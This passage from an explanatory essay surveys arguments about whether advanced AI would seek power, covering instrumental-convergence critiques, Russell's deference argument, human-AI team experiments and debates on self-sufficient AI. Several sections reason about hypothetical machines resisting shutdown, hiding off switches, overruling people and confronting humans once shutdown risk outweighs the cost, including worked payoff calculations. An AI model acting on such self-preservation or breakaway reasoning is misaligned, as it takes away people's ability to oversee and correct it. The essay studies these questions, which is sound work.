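People would lose bargaining power even if the machine only built a backup for what they supply, because their threat to cut it off would be much weaker. They may also find it hard to tell whether the machine is building a backup or preparing to leave, since it would build power stations in either case.

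### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Critics of the thesis accept that power would be useful for many goals but deny that machines would therefore pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that becoming a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try because they would rather spend the time on other things and would probably fail. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says he could use the money from a bank robbery but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

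Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help machines achieve many goals, that many machines would pursue power, and that many would pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity. The fear of catastrophe depends on the third claim, but he thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first. He points out that most people want some money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He says this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people don't find the idea very appealing.

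He then argues that the theorem doesn't fill the gap, a case he also made in an earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. One problem is that power in Turner's sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals. A machine whose goal was to save the whales or help people would seek it too. The theorem shows at most that a machine with dangerous goals would resist shutdown, but critics want to know why a machine would have dangerous goals.

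In his most inventive objection, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. If ten such states replaced "off" in the small tree above, the machine would have twelve possible outcomes, ten of them in Dreamland. By the same counting, going to Dreamland would be best for five-sixths of the possible rankings. If that predicts what machines would do, engineers can make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it doesn't, because a clever machine would see that all these states are much alike, then counting states isn't a good way to predict behaviour. The objection is serious because the result depends on how finely someone divides the world into states.

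Thorstad also denies that we can learn much about real machines by shuffling values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but nothing in his upbringing made that swap likely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options produces many more criminal versions of him without making him any more dangerous.

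Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They agree that designers will try to choose good rewards, which makes some shuffles more likely than others, but they suspect that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking are hard to find. So the dispute is about how training shapes goals, which their theorem doesn't cover.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training. Russell imagined a machine that gave everybody tumours because someone had told it to cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He accepts that machines may learn slightly wrong goals, such as caring a little too much about green tea. But he thinks the worst examples of learned goals going wrong come from very simple systems, like a game-playing agent that learned to collect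 keys instead of opening chests.

This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with real power and a long task, because a system can answer a moral question correctly without acting on the answer.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow starts with an assumption more generous to Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. For every set of desires that makes it better to seize a power station than to keep calculating digits of pi, there is an equally likely set that makes it worse.

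With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. A sure outcome could be very good or very bad, while a gamble averages several outcomes, so its expected value is usually in the middle. The sure outcome is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. This bias doesn't obviously favour survival, because keeping a new and disruptive machine running may leave more to chance than switching it off.

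He also finds biases towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices for later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources as such, and concludes that the thesis only weakly supports the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

One reader objected that for most random desires, more control over the future is very valuable, so most agents with such desires would gain power early and use it later. Suppose one first step leads to nine possible outcomes and another leads to only one. In any pair of outcomes, either is equally likely to be better, but the step with nine outcomes leads to the best of all ten nine times out of ten. Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident about what an agent with random desires would do in the case under discussion. The answer may depend on whether the agent sticks to its original plan or decides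 again at each stage.

Still, a bias towards having more choices later is much of what the reader wanted. Gallow and the reader can both accept the arithmetic and disagree about which real actions lead to more choices. Independence from people would give a machine some choices and take others away. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce a machine's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

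### What remains of the thesis

Tarsney defends a more modest version. He says one position gives a machine more power than another if the machine can bring about everything it could in the other position, and more. A machine with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, and it may give something up or take some risk to get there. Survival roughly meets this definition, since a running machine could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were off. Tarsney's version avoids the Dreamland problem because it compares what the machine can do in each position without counting states.

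Most real choices close off some options. A machine that left people, for example, would escape their control but lose their help. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what a machine with unknown goals would choose.

His proof uses a choice between two positions, which can be illustrated with ten outcomes. In the first position, the machine can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, and the other nine share the rest equally. A machine whose goal is met by every outcome but one is certain to succeed in the first position and has a 92 per cent chance in the second. A machine whose goal is met by only one outcome does better in the second position, where its chance is 25 per cent instead of 11. For some machines, partnership with people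 might be more like the first position, because it protects them from disasters but limits what they can achieve. If so, it would suit machines whose goals are met by most outcomes.

The exception is near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty. Tarsney thinks most machines would find this tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose a lot by seeking it. In the break-away inequality, *I* would be near its maximum, so only a high *C*, a low *F* or a low *p* could keep the machine in the partnership. If many parties hold power and none can hope to dominate the rest, he thinks the thesis predicts relatively little.

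Tarsney doesn't claim that seeking power always means taking it from others. If each friend in a group would accept any pizza another suggested, each would have complete power over the order. But people and machines are likely to want different things, in which case power gained by one side is at least partly lost by the other. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real machines will have anything like random goals.

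Other recent work questions the foundations of the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that defenders of the thesis need to explain what it means for something to promote a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This conflicts with one of the few biases that Gallow accepts. If the argument is correct, a machine might have no instrumental reason to stop people from retraining it, but it would still have reason to protect its electricity supply.

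### Modest goals, short-term goals and goals about people

The prediction that machines would keep seeking more applies best to open-ended goals. Mohseni relies on it to support part of the premise that machines' goals are insatiable.

A machine whose only goal was to keep one museum at 20 degrees would soon have all the heaters it could use. It might still want more and more spares, because it could never be completely certain of success, but rebellion would be a bad way to become more certain. If partnership with people gives it a 98 per cent chance of achieving its goal, rebellion would put nearly all of that chance at risk to gain at most 2 percentage points. A goal that can be met with limited resources therefore gives a machine reason to add safeguards, but seldom a reason to fight people. The exception is a machine that thinks people are the main threat to its goal, for instance because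 they plan to close the museum.

Short-term goals also weaken the case. In Gallow's example, a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to gather resources or improve its mind first, since that would delay the milk. Turner and colleagues find something similar when a machine cares only about its next step, because options beyond that step are worth nothing to it.

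For longer goals, the choice between partnership and independence depends heavily on the machine's patience. Suppose partnership is worth 60 a year to a machine for ever, while independence would be worth nothing for two years and 100 a year after that. If each year counts for half as much as the year before, partnership is worth 120 in total and independence only 50. If each year counts for nine-tenths as much, partnership is worth 600 and a successful break is worth 810. Companies may well prefer the more patient kind of machine. Tarsney observes that systems able to carry out complex plans by themselves could do people's jobs and might be enormously valuable.

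A machine that cares about people would have a reason to keep them alive, since independence would be worth nothing to it in a world without them. But it could still want to escape their control and overrule them. For example, a machine that looks after patients and thinks it knows better than they do what is good for them might lock up their cigarettes and hide its off switch so that they can't stop it.

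### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes preventing this by making the machine uncertain about the human preferences it serves, so that it has a reason to let people stop it.

Suppose the machine is considering an action that it thinks has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. People know which value is correct and will stop the machine if it is −20.

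| What the machine does | Expected value to people |
|---|---|
| Acts without letting people stop it | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Lets people decide | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

The machine best achieves its own goal by leaving the decision to people. It needs them because they know what they want and it doesn't. This complementarity comes from the goal itself, so it would remain even if the machine owned factories and power stations.

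The argument weakens if people make mistakes. If they misjudge both good and bad actions more than a third of the time, the machine in the example does better by acting without them. The argument also weakens as the machine learns. If it becomes 99 per cent sure the action is good, it does better without people who are wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. A machine could therefore stop deferring because it had come to understand people well, or because it wrongly believed it had.

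More importantly, Russell's argument applies only to machines that have this goal. A machine that wanted paperclips could be just as unsure what people wanted but have no reason to ask, except perhaps to learn how to avoid being switched off. His argument is best understood as a proposal for what to build, and it doesn't support the claim that most machines would stay with people.

### Leaving Earth instead of fighting over it

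If a machine does want independence, it might not have to fight for it. Potapov (2026) argues in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* that most discussions of conflict assume machines and people must share one planet. Machines don't need air or mild weather, and space has far more energy and raw material than Earth. A machine could therefore cooperate with people while it built up industry elsewhere, perhaps on Mars. It would import its most complex parts from Earth at first and make more of them itself over time. Potapov thinks this could take from several decades to a century.

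He builds on a model by D. Saklakov in which people may shut a machine down at each step, and the machine can remove that risk by confronting them, at a one-off loss. Suppose a machine produces 1 unit a year, and each year counts for 5 per cent less than the last. If nobody could ever shut it down, its future would be worth 20 units. With a 5 per cent chance of shutdown each year, its future is worth about 10.3, so removing the risk is worth 9.7. If confronting people would lose it 8 units, it should confront them.

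If moving some of its industry off Earth reduced the yearly chance of shutdown to 1 per cent, removing the remaining risk would be worth only about 3.2 to the machine, less than the 8 it would lose through confrontation. Early in the move, the loss might be even greater than 8, because confrontation would cut the machine off from factories on Earth that it still relied on. Potapov concludes that the possibility of leaving could make peace stable in more cases.

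This works only if the machine's losses from confrontation don't fall too quickly. By Potapov's reasoning, the machine would lose a lot from conflict early on because it depends on Earth, so its losses should fall as that dependence does. If they fell from 8 to 2 while the shutdown risk fell to 1 per cent, confrontation would be worthwhile again. His paper has no formal model that could show which effect is larger, and he describes the argument as qualitative.

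Like Barnett, Potapov expects a machine to have less reason to fight people once it is independent, since they could no longer control it and Earth would no longer limit it. That is plausible for a machine whose only worry is shutdown. But a machine with an insatiable goal could use Mars and still want Earth, which it would then be better able to take. Potapov accepts that relations between people and an independent machine would depend on alignment and institutions.

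People would also have to let the project go ahead. They might stop the launches if they feared what the machine would do once it no longer needed them, and Potapov grants that neither side may be able to make a believable promise. He suggests that people could use the early years to improve their oversight, and make the machine's access to critical supplies depend on its accepting limits. That would give them leverage only until the factories on Mars could make those supplies.

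## Experiments comparing people, machines and the two together

A machine that weighed partnership against independence would need to know how much people add to its work. Nobody can measure that for a machine that doesn't exist yet, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people attempt a task with and without an AI system. Some also test the AI alone, and these are the most direct check on the claim that people and machines each gain from the other.

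### Who gains from the team

In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with advice from an AI. The AI alone did better still, at 73 per cent.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two kinds of success. Human augmentation means a human with AI performs better than the human alone, and human-AI synergy means the two together perform better than either alone. The hotel experiment found augmentation without synergy. The same researchers did find synergy when they asked people to classify pictures of birds. People scored 81 per cent alone, the AI scored 73 per cent, and the two together scored 90 per cent.

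Augmentation means that people perform better with an AI than without it, but it doesn't show that they improve on the AI's own performance. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can beat their unaided score by accepting every answer from a more accurate AI, in which case it is unclear why anyone should involve them.

A machine gains from a human partner only if the team outperforms the machine alone. Synergy also requires the team to outperform the human alone. The complementarity argument is about machines that have become better than people at most things. A team that outperforms such a machine also outperforms the human, so synergy is the result to look for.

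### Two reviews of the evidence

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a *g* of 0.5 means the two averages differ by 5 points.

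On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.23. On the test just described, the team would score 6.4 points more than the person alone, but 2.3 points less than the better of the two.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the team beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That judgement mattered a great deal because people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems.

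Machines can quickly overtake people on a task, which counts against the complementarity argument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In late 2023, experts with PhDs scored 65 per cent on it and the best model scored 39 per cent. Within about a year, the best models had passed the experts. A scientist who improved a model's answers in 2023 could easily have been making them worse by 2025.

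Defenders of partnership can fairly reply that most of the experiments gave people and machines little chance to benefit from working together. Usually the human and the AI each did the whole task, and the human then chose between their answers. Only three experiments assigned each side its own part of the task in advance. Teams in those three beat the better performer by 0.22 on average, though with so few results this could easily be chance. Teams also seemed to do better at creating things, such as texts and images (+0.19 on average, which could also be chance), than at choosing between options (−0.27).

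The experiments also mostly involved older AI systems. In October 2026, the same researchers published a successor about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They found much the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results | 370 | 1,955 |
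| Team compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

The margins of error overlap, so the larger shortfall doesn't show that teams have become worse. The shortfall shrank to 0.20 when the researchers left out eight unusual experiments. But better AI has not produced synergy by itself.

Teams did better, compared with both people alone and the better of the two working alone, when people and AI handled different parts of the work. This only weakly supports the defenders' reply. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the patterns they found may be due to chance. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

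The finding about synergy rests on less evidence than the total of 1,955 suggests. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and these may not be typical. Results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because the review compares them with the higher of the human's and the AI's scores, and luck can inflate either one.

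AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 review. They searched for papers, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test. A second agent, from a different model family, agreed with 90 per cent of the initial decisions about which papers to consider and 83 per cent of the final ones. It found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked, but the researchers warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

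### What it takes to beat the machine

Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 cases correctly and a human reviews its answers. If the human corrects 6 of the 10 errors and changes nothing else, the team gets 96 right. But a human who corrects 3 errors and wrongly overrides 8 correct answers lowers the total to 85, which is worse than the AI alone.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They assume that when the human and the AI agree, the team gives their shared answer. The team then beats the AI alone if and only if the human corrects the AI's errors more often than they overrule its correct answers. It beats the human alone if and only if the AI corrects more of the human's errors than it introduces.

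So the person and the AI must make different errors, since a person who fails on the same cases as the AI can't correct any of its mistakes. Someone must also know whose answer to follow when the two disagree.

As the AI improves, it gets harder for a human and an AI together to outperform the AI alone. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the human corrects 60 per cent of its errors, the team does better only if the human spoils fewer than one in 15 of the AI's correct answers. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the same human must spoil fewer than one in 165.

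Campagner and colleagues also collected results from seven medical studies in which clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. The last two columns show how many times clinicians kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Rightly overruled AI | Wrongly overruled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
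| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Growths in the colon | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The last three studies found synergy. They are also the three in which the clinicians on their own were more accurate than the AI, though only slightly for the X-rays. Seven studies can't prove much, but they fit the pattern in the 2024 review.

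Campagner and colleagues call the failures in the first four studies a "dominance trap", and suggest that a much better AI can discourage people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest almost the opposite. The radiologists in the knee study hardly listened to the AI. They kept 91 per cent of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but also 84 per cent of their wrong answers when the AI was right. The specialists examining colon growths gave up 36 per cent of their right answers when the AI disagreed, but they accepted 77 per cent of its corrections and came out ahead.

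The colitis result comes from an experiment that Federico Cabitza and colleagues published in 2025, with 274 medical professionals from across Europe and three tasks of 30 cases each. The researchers simulated the AI. Synergy appeared in only one of the three tasks, where the team was about 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the clinicians alone. Slightly more than half of this gain came from cases in which the clinician and the AI were both wrong or both right at first, and the clinician then changed the answer. Part of the gain may therefore have come from taking a second look rather than from the AI's advice.

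The 2022 colon study is stronger evidence. It used a real AI tool, 21 specialists and 504 video clips, and most of the 3.4-point gain came from specialists correcting errors with the AI's help.

### A person or a second machine

Even if a machine benefits from a second opinion, that opinion could come from another machine rather than a person. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared the two options in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They had 145 people and five image-recognition programs identify animals and objects in distorted pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs, so no human had to decide when to defer.

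People and machines made mistakes on different pictures. The correlation between a person's judgements and a machine's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A person could therefore be a better partner for a machine than a second machine would be, even if both machines were more accurate than the person.

This worked only when the person and the machine were fairly close in ability. In the model, the accuracy of a human-machine pair increases with

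(*h*² + *m*² − 2*ρhm*) / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *h* and *m* are how well the human and the machine can tell the right label from the wrong ones, and *ρ* is the correlation between their judgements. For two equally good machines, *m* replaces *h*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the machines.

Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the model with correlations of 0.33 between a person and a machine and 0.71 between two machines. At these values, the person is the better partner only if *h* is at least 72 per cent of *m*. If the person's judgements were unrelated to the machine's, the threshold would still be 41 per cent. Asimov was right that a different kind of mind can be useful even when it is weaker. But in this model, if machines keep improving and people don't, a second machine eventually becomes the better partner, however differently people think.

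The statistical model also needed a measure of each side's confidence. On the most distorted pictures, human-machine pairs were right 75 per cent of the time when the model used both sides' confidence and allowed for their typical mistakes, and 64 per cent of the time when it did neither.

A language model's confidence can be difficult to measure accurately. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models' stated confidence was 80 to 100 per cent whether or not their answers were right. An alternative to asking the model is to calculate confidence from the probability it assigns to each possible answer. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* uses this approach to adapt the method of Steyvers and colleagues to language models.

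### Chess teams

Chess is the best-known example of people improving on a machine that was already better than they were. After the computer Deep Blue defeated him in 1997, the former world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a human and a computer play as a team, known as a centaur. *The centaur programmer* (2023) describes a 2005 tournament open to computers, champions and mixed teams. The mixed teams beat the computers, which few spectators had expected, although they had expected the computers to beat the champions.

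*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that centaurs, teams of people and chess programs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in a series of "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Players said they had learned where their own judgement was better than the program's, even though the program was stronger overall. Defenders of complementarity have this kind of partnership in mind, but laboratory experiments have seldom produced it.

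The human's role then shrank. In Kasparov's account, summarised in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), the human at first handled strategy and the computer tactics. As programs improved, the human increasingly did "quality control", checking that the computer's moves fitted the overall plan. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, note that today's best programs, such as Stockfish, are far stronger than Deep Blue was.

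There is better evidence that the human contribution to human-computer chess teams has declined than that people now contribute nothing. The stronger claim is common, and it is plausible because a program that rarely errs gives a person few mistakes to correct and many chances to replace a good move with a worse one. But the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 can't confirm it, since they came before today's programs, and Kasparov's account describes a smaller role for people rather than no role. Ciancarini and Pareschi reviewed 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that measured synergy between humans and AI.

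Shoresh tested whether human judgement could help a far stronger program. He paired Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with Maia, a program trained to imitate human players. The results suggested that the pairing could in principle gain a lot, if there were a way to work out which program to follow.

This gives the complementarity argument only limited support, because the "human" in Shoresh's team was a program, Maia. If human-like judgement still improves a machine's chess, the machine can get it from Maia instead of a person. Two kinds of thinking can therefore continue to complement each other even when machines do both.

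### Needs and aims

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that synergy also leaves out how much the team gains and what resources the gain requires. If a team gets one more case in 1,000 right than the AI does alone, that counts as synergy even if the human takes a week over it. That week would matter to a machine deciding whether to keep a partner, especially if it could have used the time for something else.

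In other ways, the experiments may understate how much machines need people. The 2024 review left out tasks that a human or an AI can't do alone, because there would be no separate scores to compare, but those are the tasks on which one side depends most on the other. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 report that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. An AI could beat every radiologist at reading scans and still need someone to position the patient and repair the scanner. People also do much of the work of building and running AI systems.

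A list of present strengths doesn't show what future machines will lack. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) considers human scientists better than AI at physical work, at adapting and at recognising which questions matter, and calls their abilities complementary. He also helped pioneer robot scientists and supports a project to automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Like Licklider, he describes a real partnership without expecting machines to keep needing it.

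We can learn even less from the experiments about what a future machine would want. People chose the tasks and decided what counted as a good answer, and the AI could not choose to work for itself. A machine with other aims might have no use for better diagnoses, even if a doctor could help it make them.

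## How much AI systems still depend on people

Experiments on human-AI teams measure how well the two do a task together, but they leave out the work of keeping the AI running. A chatbot runs on chips in a data centre, which need electricity whenever they are working. The chips turn nearly all of it into heat, which pumps and fans must carry away before the chips overheat. Technicians replace the parts that fail, and cables connect the data centre to users.

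Making new chips takes a much longer chain of work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, describes the main steps in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The industry needs very pure quartz from specialised mines to make silicon wafers. Lithography machines etch circuits into the wafers, and builders put up data centres to house the finished chips and power stations to run them. Every step relies on machines made by other machines, from materials that people mined and transported.

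People still work all along this chain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee mentions miners, people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and thousands of workers in Taiwan who know which settings a particular chip-making machine needs. He supposes that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work and keep people on partly because machines break down.

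The people who run the power supply could stop an AI almost at once, because a data centre stops soon after its backup power runs out. The people who make its chips could soon stop it growing, but would need years to shut it down. If chip-making stopped and 5 per cent of existing chips failed each year, just over half would still be working 13 years later.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for when machines would no longer need human work. She defines it as AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. This would be the fullest form of material independence. She suggested the milestone because people kept arguing about whether artificial general intelligence already existed, and she wanted one that would be harder to argue about.

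Self-sufficient AIs would have to maintain their infrastructure and expand it. At first they might multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. When they could gain no more that way, they would need more mines, factories and power stations. They would also have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says today's systems clearly can't do all this. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

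Cotra's definition depends on what people let machines do as well as what machines can do. An AI might be able to run robots that repair power stations, but if people had always done the repairs themselves, those robots might not exist when the people died. In principle, people could keep AI dependent on them by refusing to hand over the work, but Cotra thinks AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate as soon as machines can do everything, because it will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

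On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she describes how people might help to make themselves unnecessary, a worry Butler also had in 1863. She expects AI to outperform the best human experts at anything they can do from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. Such systems could use human labour to build robots, and perhaps a year or two later they would be running the chip factories, gathering the raw materials and doing the repairs. She thinks this would be a goal whether people or AIs were in charge.

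Even a hostile AI has a reason not to kill everyone before it is self-sufficient, because it would destroy itself too. This dependence is much weaker protection against an AI that wants to rule people. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical jobs for them.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three thresholds that an industry could cross on the way to doing without people. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything by themselves, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output.

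Farming hasn't reached even the lowest of these. If nobody did any farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve, as people would have in the year 1000. Yet Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without the machines.

These two losses add up to more than 190 per cent because a tractor and its driver need each other. The same wheat is lost whichever of them is missing, so the sum counts it twice. The total can also be less than 100 per cent. If a house has two generators and either can power it alone, losing one makes no difference, so each contributes nothing by this measure. Subtracting the machines' share of the work from 100 per cent therefore doesn't show how much an industry depends on people.

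The following table uses invented numbers to show how an industry might pass through the three thresholds.

| | Output with both | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Just past adequacy | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Just past parity | 100 | 40 | 35 |
| Past supremacy | 100 | 105 | 5 |

Machines still need people after parity. In the table, an industry just past parity loses 60 per cent of its output without them. The third column matters most to a machine deciding whether to keep its human partners, because dividing it by the second gives *θ* in Mohseni's bargaining model.

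At supremacy, people no longer contribute enough to justify the effort of dealing with them or the food they eat. Cotra thinks this is already true in chess.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chips, factories and power stations. If people stopped doing AI research and left it to agents, she thinks it would probably stall within weeks. But she wouldn't be very surprised to learn that AI had already reached adequacy in research, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could only just manage it. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AIs would need far less data to learn physical skills, so production would follow once there were enough robots.

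Being able to make chips without people wouldn't be enough to make machines self-sufficient. Suppose there are a million chips, a tenth of them wear out each year, and machines working alone can make 50,000 a year. The number of chips would fall towards 500,000, where production would only just replace the losses, and it wouldn't grow again unless the machines made more chips each year.

### Hands and repairs

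Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen. He and Cotra are closer on machine intelligence than on self-sufficiency. He has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, and his doubts are mostly about the bodies it would need.

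A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Lee understands that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, while picking something up without crushing it is hard. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what a human hand feels, so they can't train robots on it. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

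Cotra suspects that poor software, rather than poor hardware, keeps today's humanoid robots from being very useful. This matters a great deal for her forecast because better software could improve every robot that already exists, whereas better hands would mean building new ones.

Lee's other doubt is about durability. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. This is probably his best argument, because it would still apply if robots had excellent hands and software. A fleet of robots can maintain itself only if each robot works for longer between breakdowns than other robots must spend repairing it. If a robot works for 100 hours and then needs 20 hours of robot labour, including the work of making the parts, the fleet has 80 hours left for other work.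 If it needs 120 hours, the fleet will gradually wear out, even if a very capable AI is running it.

He also argues from experience. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where a company called Starship was delivering lunches by robot. The robots were little more than boxes on wheels that drove at four miles an hour, but they worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software could already handle 99 per cent of cases, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

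These examples show that good prototypes can take many years to spread, but they are weaker evidence about a world in which AI can do the engineering. Starship had to rely on human engineers to make its robots more reliable, whereas Cotra's forecast assumes that AI will become far more capable while companies automate the physical work. Anyone who accepts that assumption has reason to give less weight to how slowly robots improved without help from such AI.

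### How many robots would be enough

Cotra believes manufacturers are already producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they make 10,000 this year and double production every year, their total output will reach about 10 million after ten years, pass 100 million in the 14th year and pass a billion in the 17th.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. That is about as fast as annual doubling, so he and Cotra largely agree on how quickly factories can grow. They disagree about whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of the trend and how many would be needed. Cotra thinks a reasonably large AI civilisation would need millions of robot bodies, which ten years of doubling could supply.

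But not all the robots built would necessarily still be working. Without repairs, about 5 million would be working in the tenth year if each lasted a year, and about 100,000 if each lasted a week.

Cotra sees a possible alternative to robots. Very capable AI might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves, which would avoid the problem of building hands out of steel and plastic. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he compares it to building an artificial bird that can land on a branch, which engineers are still nowhere near doing even though aircraft outperform birds in some respects. He thinks such a technology could take decades to develop.

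### Know-how that nobody has written down

Even with enough robots, AI might not know how to do all the work. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because much of what the workers knew was never in the books.

Cotra replies that companies will want to automate these jobs for profit, so they will train AI on them while the workers are still there. She adds that AI may become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

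Lee wasn't sure that automating chip plants would be so profitable, since replacing the workers might save their salaries without producing many more chips. Collier pointed out that companies trying to build plants in the United States run into a shortage of trained people. Cotra added that AI companies were already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Lee agreed that more plants would make money, but suggested that the real difficulty might be moving Taiwanese expertise to America.

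If so, that expertise may be just as hard to turn into training data for a machine. But a machine that did acquire it could pass it on to every other plant by copying a file, while each new human technician has to learn it again. Tacit knowledge therefore seems more likely to delay the first automated plant than later ones.

### The last one per cent

Lee doesn't expect factories to replace people with humanoid robots one for one. For most tasks, a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid one, and it can do most of the work if a person brings it parts and repairs it when it breaks. Companies might automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job this way and go on hiring people for the rest, so Lee thinks humans and robots will probably remain complements for a long time.

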